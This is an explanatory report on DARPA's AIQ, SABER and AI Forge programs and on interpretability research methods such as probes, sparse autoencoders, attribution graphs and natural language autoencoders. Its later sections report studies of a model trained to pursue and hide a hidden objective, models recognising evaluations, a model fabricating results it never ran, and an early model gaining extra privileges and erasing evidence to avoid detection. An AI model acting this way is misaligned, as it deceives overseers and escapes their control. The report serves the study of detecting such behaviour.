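Through its AI Quantified (AIQ) program, DARPA is trying to predict mathematically what a generative AI system can and cannot do. The agency held a meeting for prospective applicants in June 2024, advertised in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day*. DARPA states in the solicitation that methods for guaranteeing the capabilities and limits of AI systems "do not currently exist".

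As with the 30,000 trials, a test's statistical guarantee covers only conditions like those tested. DARPA's *AIQ* similarly criticizes current evaluation, comparing it to giving a person a quiz. It says a model might answer differently if someone merely reworded the question.

AIQ assigns one group of researchers, with expertise in fields such as mathematics and statistics, to develop a theory that extends such guarantees, and a second group to test the theory on real models, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. The researchers are to assess capabilities "without access to internals", according to the notice on HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. The approach could therefore work on commercial models whose owners keep the inner workings secret. But because AIQ does not study those workings, it would not by itself explain why a model produced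 a particular output.

The AIQ program was active in 2026 but had not solved its problem. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (December 2025) announced that the software company had won a $3.7 million contract to lead the program's testing. Shafto reviewed AIQ after one year in the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. He described "promising avenues" toward guarantees, but said the field in general still had "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

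SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, studies GARD's concern outside the laboratory. Most attacks on AI had been demonstrated where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's launch announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025). Those results may not hold in a real battle. For example, an altered sign that fools a camera may not fool a vehicle that also measures distances with a laser.

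DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan to assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in field exercises of at least seven days. The attackers may use physical objects, electronic warfare or hacking, as long as the effect is on the AI. They will know a lot about the system in some trials and almost nothing in others. DARPA will score them on how badly they degrade the system and the decisions of the person supervising it, and will also measure the computing power they use.

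The same document limits SABER to systems that classify or detect, which excludes language models. It also excludes funding for defenses, although the red team will tell the operators what it finds.

DARPA had planned to start the work in early November 2025, but the known contracts date from February 1, 2026. BidPulsar lists Lockheed Martin's contract at $4,699,075, and HigherGov lists BAE Systems' at up to $3,888,370 over two years. As of December 2026, the work is less than halfway done. The public may never see much of it, since the exercises require a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

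### How much of the plan was new?

By July 2025, the federal government had been funding interpretability and robustness research for years. It had also funded work on control in the broad sense, through an NSF project at Princeton to build a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and steps in when they become unsafe. None of the six programs was devoted to control in the narrower sense, which deals with models that may be working against their operators. Cooperation between agencies also had precedents. NIST helped run the tests for IARPA's TrojAI, and DARPA had already named NIST as a partner in AIQ.

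The plan's main addition was a joint program of DARPA, NSF and CAISI covering all three fields and directed at frontier models. No earlier program had filled this role. XAI ended before ChatGPT existed, TrojAI reached language models late and tested only small ones, and SABER does not cover language models. AIQ studies generative AI, but from the outside. For AI Forge, by contrast, DARPA drew the research problems partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies.

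DARPA signed the Kitware, Lockheed Martin and BAE contracts after the plan came out, but it had issued the solicitations for all three before. The contracts therefore belong in the baseline for measuring what the plan changed, as does any later spending on AIQ and SABER that DARPA had already planned.

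## What is AI Forge, and how does it choose and pay for research?

AI Forge offers American universities money for research projects of up to a year, on problems that government agencies and AI companies chose together. DARPA and NSF developed the program "in close collaboration" with CAISI, according to NSF. It is the technology development program that the Action Plan called for. DARPA took the program's three research areas from the plan's sentence calling for it, which DARPA quotes in a footnote to the program's research agenda.

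The Action Plan did not specify how the three agencies should divide the work, and the agencies did not explain this at the launch. DARPA has been the most visible of the three. It issued the first notice to universities and employs the program's manager, Matthew Marge.

According to DARPA's program page, AI Forge is based on the hypothesis that "pre-competitive" research in the three areas can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Pre-competitive research is work that rival companies can share because none of them is selling it yet. NSF calls this idea a "principle" on its own page, but "hypothesis" is more accurate because no AI Forge project has tested it yet.

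### From a workshop to a first round

In January 2026, six months after the Action Plan came out, DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA reports that they reached consensus on the main research challenges. DARPA also drew on the text of the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote it. It does not name the companies, and its description of who attended does not mention universities, which were to do the research.

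On June 1, 2026, DARPA announced AI Forge, published fifteen research challenges and asked universities what they could contribute. It grouped the challenges into three "thrusts" of five, with one thrust for each area in the Action Plan, and promised to revisit the challenges every six months.

The request to universities was a request for information (RFI), DARPA-SN-26-80. An RFI cannot itself lead to an award. In a letter to researchers, reposted online as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge wrote that the answers would shape a later solicitation for abstracts, which would end in the first "Pitch Day".

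Universities had three weeks to reply. Each could send one response of up to eight pages, approved by its vice president for research, provost or someone of similar rank. DARPA would not read submissions from individual professors. At the University of Colorado Boulder, the research office asked professors for their contributions by June 16, which left six days to combine them. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) allowed each contributor 250 words on research achievements and 250 on facilities.

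Several questions in DARPA's RFI, *AI Forge Program* (2026), were about paperwork. DARPA asked whether a university had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard terms within 30 days of being chosen. Universities that had not were asked to name the terms that usually caused delay, such as those on intellectual property or publication. The question makes sense because the projects are so short that a four-month contract negotiation would last a third as long as the research.

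DARPA also told universities that it would show their answers to national security staff from frontier AI companies once those companies joined the program. It therefore warned the universities to leave out any confidential business information they had no right to share.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses, so it will not run short of applicants. It described them as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand", but that overstates what they show, because responding committed a university to nothing and few research universities would ignore a possible new source of federal money.

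In the roughly nine weeks after the RFI deadline, the organizers issued a solicitation for the first funding round and stopped taking abstracts. On August 27, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page by GovSignals, the software company that runs the program's website, listed "Cycle 1" as closed.

### How an abstract becomes a project

DARPA and NSF planned a "forum" of universities, companies and government bodies, with a nonprofit to administer it. Riverside Research is that nonprofit, and the agencies do not handle applications themselves. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives the selection procedure and the answers to applicants' questions as of August 26.

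Suppose a professor wants to find out why AI agents that plan aircraft maintenance do well for hundreds of steps and then start ordering the wrong parts. Her project matches one of the fifteen challenges, so she decides to apply.

Riverside Research sends the solicitation to forum members, so a professor's university has to join before she can apply. Each university, whatever its size, may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, so she also has to compete with her colleagues. If two abstracts arrive from the same university, the reviewers will read only the first one that follows the rules. For the RFI, DARPA had counted only the last. She may submit the abstract herself, but she must attach a letter of endorsement signed by the university's administration, which gives the university a way to choose between its teams.

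The abstract can be at most five pages long. The applicant sends it with a cover sheet, an estimate of the resources she needs, a list of any existing intellectual property, forms about foreign participants, and a CV for each key team member. She must be the only principal investigator (the person responsible for the project) and must spend at least 20% of her working time, or one day a week, on it from start to finish.

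She can add as many co-investigators as she likes, including some from other universities, and they can appear on any number of abstracts. So even though each university is limited to one abstract, she could still have joined a team elsewhere if her administration had endorsed a colleague's idea.

Riverside Research passes the abstracts to the program's Governing Council, which decides who will present at Pitch Day. The professor or a co-investigator can present in person, which the organizers prefer, or by video. Her university normally pays for the trip. After the presentations, the council picks the winners, and Riverside Research tells the teams.

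The Governing Council therefore makes both key decisions, but GovSignals does not list its members. It names thirteen government sponsors of the program, including IARPA, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, and the Army, Navy and Air Force, but no companies as participants. DARPA, however, describes a forum in which industry helps to "identify, fund, and manage" the research. Whether companies have a vote matters because they helped define the problems and could later use the solutions.

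If the professor wins, her university signs a subcontract with Riverside Research. The project runs for twelve months and ends with a demonstration to the Governing Council. GovSignals does not describe a shared test for all the projects like the one IARPA used in TrojAI.

If a researcher isn't selected, she can revise her idea and try again. The organizers expect to issue a solicitation about every six months, but her project must fit the challenges published for the round she enters.

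All this is closer to DARPA's way of working than to NSF's, because the sponsors set the questions in advance.

### Who may take part

Only US universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories and non-academic federal agencies cannot take part, even as junior partners. The ban also covers two kinds of institution that do much of the government's technical work: federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for the government, and university affiliated research centers, which are attached to universities and have long-term ties to the Pentagon. Johns Hopkins University is a member of the forum, for example, but its Applied Physics Laboratory could not join a team because it is a university affiliated research center.

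The exclusion of these university centers is a little surprising, because DARPA had asked universities in the RFI about their agreements with such centers, as a possible source of engineers for research that needs a lot of computing. Companies and consultants, by contrast, can work on a project if Riverside Research approves.

Principal investigators and co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. In June, DARPA had expected to apply the same limit to all "key research personnel". The rules for the first cycle were looser and allowed a researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, to serve as a technical lead. The scope of this limit matters in computer science, where many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers come from abroad.

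Each foreign participant must submit a written justification, an official visitor form and two identity documents, and must get the government's approval before taking part in the pitch stage. These requirements also apply to permanent residents, so a professor with a green card may lead a project but needs approval before pitching it. A team with no foreign members must return a signed form saying so.

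Despite these checks, the organizers classify the work as "fundamental research", a term that federal policy uses for science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. AI Forge should therefore leave a much fuller public record than DARPA's SABER program, whose exercises require a security clearance.

### Budgets, computing and licenses

In the RFI, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, for projects costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher". The organizers capped projects at $1.5 million each for the first cycle, but the cap may change in later cycles.

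The $1.5 million has to cover overhead, which a university charges for buildings and administration. If a university adds 55% to every direct cost, a team at the cap has about $968,000 to spend on research ($1.5 million divided by 1.55). That would pay for nine or ten people for a year at $100,000 each, including benefits. Teams may also spend the money on students' tuition, travel and subcontractors.

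An AI Forge project can get up to about $1.5 million and has to spend it within twelve months. By comparison, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program gave its projects about $1 million each.

Computing is provided on top of an award's main budget. The organizers told applicants to leave cloud and hardware costs out of that budget and to estimate separately how much computing time or model use they would need. They set no fixed limit but wanted a realistic estimate. Computing could be the most valuable part of an award, because a project that runs a frontier model millions of times can cost more in computing than in salaries.

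In the first cycle, teams were to use models through the cloud rather than on their own machines. This is no obstacle for the professor studying maintenance agents, since her challenge is to explain failures without seeing inside the model. But it could be a serious obstacle for researchers who want to find the internal mechanism behind a decision, because a company's ordinary cloud service returns a model's answers but not the intermediate numbers it computed. DARPA has promised universities access to frontier models, but GovSignals did not make clear in its answers to applicants whether that includes access to the models' inner workings.

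The intellectual property rules call for teams to release what they produce under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0. That license lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying, as long as they keep the legal notices, and it includes permission to use the contributors' relevant patents. Teams can use a similar license if the government agrees. In June, DARPA had given the MIT License as its example, which is shorter and does not mention patents.

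Universities that accept this give up some of their usual ability, under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, to patent inventions from federally funded research and charge for their use. DARPA told universities not to answer the RFI if they would not accept a shared arrangement.

AI companies may benefit most, since they could build a team's method into their products for free. DARPA intends this, because it wants to reduce the risk of working on these problems until companies find them worth investing in. Open licensing also fits the economic case for publicly funding research that every developer can use. But foreign companies and armed forces can use the software too, which is a disadvantage for a national security program.

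### Fifteen challenges become nine

By November 25, DARPA had replaced the research agenda. The forum's home page on that date, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists nine challenges grouped into four thrusts, taken from a DARPA report for "Cycle 2". (GovSignals also uses a new name for CAISI there, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The table lists shortened versions of the challenges' subjects.

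| Thrust | Cycle 1, June 2026 | Cycle 2, by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI interpretability | Causes of model behavior; failures after many steps; automated explanation; AI agents; evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Predicting emerging failure; establishing causal accountability |
| AI control | Steerability; provenance; sandboxing; control during operation; predictive evaluation | Enforcing authorized bounds; verifying steerability as conditions change; controlling autonomous research |
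| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Preserving missions against adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available through disruption |
| AI assurance | (no such thrust) | Verifying scientific results beyond human expertise; maintaining mission assurance over time |

DARPA had expected to make only "several" awards a year, so most of the fifteen original challenges would have gone without a project in the first year. With nine challenges, it can cover a larger share of its agenda. The new challenges are also broader, so a topic that no longer has its own challenge may still fit under another. For example, a project on corrupted training data could probably fit under keeping AI secure through disruption, but a project on automated explanation would be harder to place.

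A team that lost in the first cycle might have to rewrite its proposal because of the change. The professor with the maintenance agents is fairly lucky, because tracing a failure to its cause is now part of "Establish Causal Accountability".

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". In the first cycle, the thrust covered a system's whole life, from its training and the record of its components to the limits, corrections and tests applied once it is in use. This is the broad sense of the term, but DARPA also covered the narrow sense by asking researchers to account for agents whose goals differ from their operators'.

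One addition to the control thrust is a challenge on AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. In June, DARPA had mentioned such systems only as one application of a more general problem.

### What "AI assurance" adds

Assurance means showing that a system is good enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as aviation often do this with an assurance case, a written argument in which evidence supports each claim. For a drone that lands by itself, one claim might be that it will not land on a person. The evidence could include flight tests, an analysis of what happens if a camera fails, and a record of who can order the drone to climb again.

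Both assurance challenges have predecessors in the first report. The one on scientific results was listed under interpretability, where it fit poorly because people can often check a result without understanding the system that produced it. The one on mission assurance resembles a challenge that DARPA had classed as a control problem. The new thrust therefore mostly regroups existing work. It also takes AI Forge somewhat beyond the sentence in the Action Plan that created it, and closer to the plan's separate section on evaluation.

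Some scientific results are much easier to check than others. If an AI system produces a mathematical proof in a suitable format, a computer can verify every line, but nobody can quickly confirm that a battery material it proposes will last for ten years, and experts may be unable to follow the reasoning behind the proposal. DARPA wanted new methods for results that are hard to check, including better ways of collecting expert opinion and AI systems that act as judges. It also wanted ways to find out whether those judges are reliable.

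One way to test an AI judge is to plant errors in scientific reports and count how many it finds. Suppose it finds 80 out of 100. A new error of the same kind then has a 20% chance of getting past it. If a second judge is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, the chance that both miss the error is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

But two AI models that learned from much the same data may well overlook the same things. If the second judge misses every error that the first one misses, the chance that both miss an error stays at 20%. A research team would need to measure how often the judges fail together as well as how often each one fails. It would also need planted errors that resemble real ones, which are difficult to create when the science is beyond human experts.

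DARPA wanted the outcome to be an "evidence package" that identifies errors in the AI's work and combines the uncertain judgments of people and machines into an overall assessment. Other scientists could then decide how much to rely on the result.

The other assurance challenge is that test results can go out of date. An agency may approve an AI agent in March after careful tests, but by June the supplier may have replaced the underlying model, or the agency may be using the agent for something else. The March results might still be valid or might be worthless. Repeating every test would be safest, but the next update could arrive before the tests are finished.

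A technique from the first report could reduce that work. DARPA called it behavioral "diff testing", after the programs that software developers use to list the differences between two versions of a file. Testers might give the old and new models the same 10,000 requests and compare the answers. If 150 pairs of answers differ, people can examine those 150 cases instead of all 10,000. This is a good way to find new faults, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both versions make. It works best for answers that a computer can compare, such as a choice of spare part, because two written summaries can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing.

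DARPA had also asked for tests in which the evaluators interfere. In an ordinary test of an agent that routes supply trucks, evaluators would give it a map and a list of deliveries and score its plan. In the tests DARPA wanted, they might close a bridge halfway through, or give the agent two contradictory reports, to see how it copes. They would also try to estimate the risk of rare disasters, not just average performance, because an agent that delivers 99% of supplies on time could still send a convoy into a minefield.

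### No winners announced

On August 26, 2026, the forum's website showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. That number is very close to the "nearly 130" responses DARPA reported, so the list probably consists mostly of universities that answered the RFI, and being on it would show little more than interest. The list included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Harvard, West Point and many smaller institutions, but not Stanford or Princeton. Universities not on the list can still work on projects as partners of other universities.

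No newer count had appeared by November 25. Neither DARPA's program page, as of October 24, nor the forum's home page a month later named a winning team or gave a date for Pitch Day. The home page still listed the next schedule as coming out "on October 23rd".

Even so, the first cycle may not have stalled. The council may already have made its choices, because Riverside Research informs teams directly and has to negotiate subcontracts before any project can begin. Applicants were also due to receive the date of Pitch Day, which they needed for their forms. But by late November AI Forge had published a second research agenda without announcing any projects under the first, and DARPA cannot have based the new agenda on results from those projects.

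The delay also pushes back the program's first results. If the first teams start work in January 2027, they will demonstrate their results around January 2028, two and a half years after the Action Plan asked for breakthroughs. If DARPA keeps to its six-month schedule, it will have revised the challenges at least twice more by then.

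## What should interpretability research deliver, and how close is it?

In the June 2026 agenda for AI Forge, DARPA set "operational interpretability" as the goal of its interpretability research. It wanted explanations that would help people anticipate a system's failures and supervise it on the job, and it wanted researchers to measure how useful these explanations were on realistic military tasks. It also wanted explanations to suit the user, because an engineer repairing a model needs different information from an officer deciding whether to act on its output.

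Suppose an intelligence unit uses AI to read thousands of incoming reports and flag the urgent ones. If researchers met DARPA's five interpretability challenges, military staff could do the following:

- Before relying on the model, an analyst could find out which internal mechanism makes it flag a report, and predict which reports it will miss.
- If an AI agent that has managed the unit's files for three weeks starts losing reports, an investigator could find the step where it went wrong from records of its behavior alone.
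- Software could write an explanation for every flagged report, check that the explanation is accurate, and word it differently for analysts and engineers. DARPA wanted this for images, audio and other sensor data as well as text.
- A supervisor could see an agent's goal and plan, what it has stored in memory, and why it chose a particular tool.
- A military laboratory could judge a scientific result from an AI system even if the work was beyond its own experts.

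DARPA's newer agenda, on GovSignals' home page, also asks researchers to detect failures early enough to act, and to establish how to correct them.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers use most of the methods below to try to work out what those numbers represent and how the model uses them.

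The simplest method is the linear probe, which TrojAI's researchers used to detect active trojans. A researcher might collect 1,000 reports about ambushes and 1,000 about other things, run the model on each, and record the activations *h* at one layer. Software then looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

come out close to 1 for the ambush reports and close to 0 for the rest. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If *w*·*h* + *b* is 2, the probe gives an 88% chance that the report is about an ambush.

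Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. But a probe can detect only what researchers thought to look for. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody specified in advance. Researchers can't simply read these off the model's artificial neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. The autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. It has two parts:

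Encoder: *a* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

Decoder: *ĥ* = *W*_d*a* + *b*_d

The encoder computes how active each feature is, and ReLU turns any negative value into zero. The decoder adds up the active features to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can. Training adjusts the numbers in both parts to make this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ|)

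The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the features, and *λ* sets its weight. Suppose one version of the autoencoder has an error of 0.1 and a total activity of 6, while another has an error of 0.3 and a total activity of 2. With *λ* at 0.1, their losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the sparser but less accurate version. With *λ* at 0.01, the losses are 0.16 and 0.32, so training favors the more accurate version.

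Someone then has to label the features, usually by reading the passages in which each is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in the loss rewards a feature for being understandable. A label may also describe something that only correlates with what the feature does.

### Which feature causes the decision?

A small made-up model shows why this matters. Suppose the model that flags urgent reports has two features. *M* is 1 if a report mentions casualties and 0 if it doesn't. *C* is 1 if the report is in capital letters and 0 if it isn't. The model computes

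score = 4*M* + 0*C* − 2

and flags the report if the score is above zero. Of 100 reports, 50 mention casualties, and 45 of those are in capitals because soldiers tend to type urgent news that way. Only 5 of the other 50 are in capitals.

The formula ignores *C*, but *C* matches the model's decision in 90 of the 100 reports, so an analyst who cannot see the formula could mistake it for a good explanation. The analyst can check by taking a report in which both features are 1, which gives a score of 2, and changing one feature at a time. Setting *C* to 0 leaves the score at 2, so the model still flags the report. Setting *M* to 0 lowers the score to −2, and the model no longer flags it.

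If the unit then got new software that prints everything in ordinary type, the model would keep flagging reports, but an officer who believed in *C* would expect it to stop.

Activation patching applies the same test to a real model. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "three casualties" and "no casualties", and saves the activations. She then reruns one prompt, replacing the activations at a chosen layer and word with those saved from the other. If the model's answer changes to the one it gave for the other prompt, the answer depends on information at that layer and word.

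If the answer doesn't change, she has learned less. Suppose the score were 4 × max(*M*, *E*) − 2, where *E* is 1 if a report requests a medical evacuation. In a report with both features, setting *M* to 0 wouldn't change the score, even though a mention of casualties is enough on its own to get a report flagged. Real models can also have more than one route to the same answer.

### Tracing an answer through the model

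Attribution graphs extend the search for causes from a single feature to the chain of steps behind an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how they build one at Anthropic:

1. They train a replacement for the parts of the model that process information within each word's position. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and its features can feed into all later layers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.
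2. They run the replacement on one prompt and add back whatever error remains, so that its output matches the original model's exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 3.
4. Software removes the minor features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses 20% of the behavior explained.
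5. Researchers group and label what is left, and test the result by changing activations in the original model.

The testing is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original in a different way. Without the added error terms, the largest replacement for a small research model picked the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones. The graphs also can't show why a model moved information from one word to another, because the method holds that part of the computation fixed.

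The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model had first identified Texas and then its capital, while also using a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

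This is strong causal evidence about a single short sentence. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even those examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They had no objective measure of satisfying insight, so the quarter is a rough estimate by people who know the method well. An outside team might do worse, and the method might also do worse on an intelligence report, which is much longer than the sentence about Dallas.

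### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An attribution graph explains a chosen output, but an auditor may only suspect that something is wrong. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem they had not been told about. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

The objective was to please reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's group gave the model this objective. The group added documents about a fictitious Oxford study to the training data. The study listed 52 biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, but one was a bias against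 advising people to see a doctor. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide what it was doing.

Three of the four teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

The experiment shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the documents about the fictitious study. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to the training data. The Pentagon would rarely have that access for a commercial model.

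### Google DeepMind's negative results

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. A military system would realistically face such prompts, because its enemies won't write theirs to resemble the system's training data.

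Linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoders and required little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

In a separate study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion. They found that sparse autoencoders looked promising for tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods could achieve similar results. They don't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other purposes. They also cite earlier successes, including one using features to remove bias from a classifier, but note that each of those studies examined only one example in detail.

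A probe has an advantage in these contests because researchers choose what it detects. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes the point that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features nobody has thought of. This is a fair defense, but it requires the features to be real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, so the figure for a real model could be higher or lower.

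Anthropic is still pursuing the method. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports early work on a version that averages activations over a whole conversation turn.

### Explanations in plain English

The most important new tool of 2026 is probably the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed form is English text. One copy of the model turns a word's activations into a short description, and another copy reconstructs the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

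The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method helped find a fault before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model had begun to represent the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They could check this explanation by looking at the data, without trusting the autoencoder.

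Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the search for the hidden objective, this time with an AI agent as the auditor. Agents that could use a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the result depended on which layer the researchers examined, and descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. Agents that could search the right part of the training data found the fictitious study almost immediately, without needing interpretability.

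The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one might correctly indicate that a text is about Korean history but name a chronicle the text never mentions. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur over several words and confirming important findings with another method.

Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a good reconstruction doesn't prove an explanation is good, because a description can contain enough information to rebuild the activations without being a true account of what they do. Similarly, a clerk can use a license plate number to look up a car's color, even though the number doesn't describe the color.

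The best reply is an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations, which made odd answers much more common.

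Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the model "believed" even numbers would be penalized. The causal connection is arguably more useful for an operator to know. In another experiment, however, the researchers tried to change a poem's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the edit worked only about half the time.

### Checks before a model's release

Natural language autoencoders may be most valuable for checking whether a model recognizes a test and so might be gaming it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if the autoencoder's description of any point referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text.

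By comparison, they counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. The percentages don't measure the probability that a model thinks it is in a test. The method can also miss cases, and on one evaluation it found fewer than were evident from the model's own statements. But it helps testers examine whether good behavior in a test would continue outside it.

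By September 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes giving an AI investigator transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning. The investigator used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

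In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs", although the model had not run anything. The autoencoder described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

An ordinary check would have caught this fabrication, because the model had no tool for running code in that session. The activations added evidence that the model represented the result as invented, which suggests deception more than confusion. This distinction is useful to engineers, who would need to correct deception and confusion differently.

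The investigation cannot show how often such things happen, because the transcripts came from a set that already looked concerning. The activations also came from an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic was assessing its own product when it judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant problem with the model's aims.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts a more serious case. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations called the cleanup an attempt to avoid detection. An investigator who saw only the actions might have taken the cleanup for ordinary tidying.

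### Do the explanations predict behavior?

A description that helps an engineer after a failure may not help anyone foresee the next one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether explanations from tools that read a model's activations help predict its behavior. An AI predictor reads a transcript and a claim about how the model would have behaved if something had been changed, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. One predictor works from the transcript alone, while others can also make up to five requests to the tools. If the explanations are useful, the predictors with tools should do better than the one without.

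Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and colleagues tested several interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders, on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Apparently, none did better than predicting from the transcript alone.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness in their own work on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave it 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the right answer, but in the last it marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether the autoencoder's description revealed that the square had misled the model. To find the true answer, they removed the square and ran the question again. Their improvements to the autoencoder raised its scores on most other tests but not on this one.

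One possible explanation is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, reading activations won't be enough to predict behavior, and researchers will have to experiment on models. The negative result does not cover activation patching, which changes activations, because the prediction test allowed tools only to read them.

### How much understanding is attainable?

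Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a nearly complete account of a model's mechanisms or for tools that answer particular questions. Lindsey and colleagues have the larger goal of reverse engineering how models work on the inside. They compare their tools to early microscopes, which were valuable for what scientists discovered with them, and say interpretability researchers are still looking for the right basic concepts. On this view, explaining a quarter of the prompts is a promising start.

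Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge a method more practically, by whether it beats the simplest alternative at something people need. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise argues for judging the field by the improvements it enables. One argument for this view is that companies replace their models every few months, so a complete account of one model might arrive after everyone has stopped using it.

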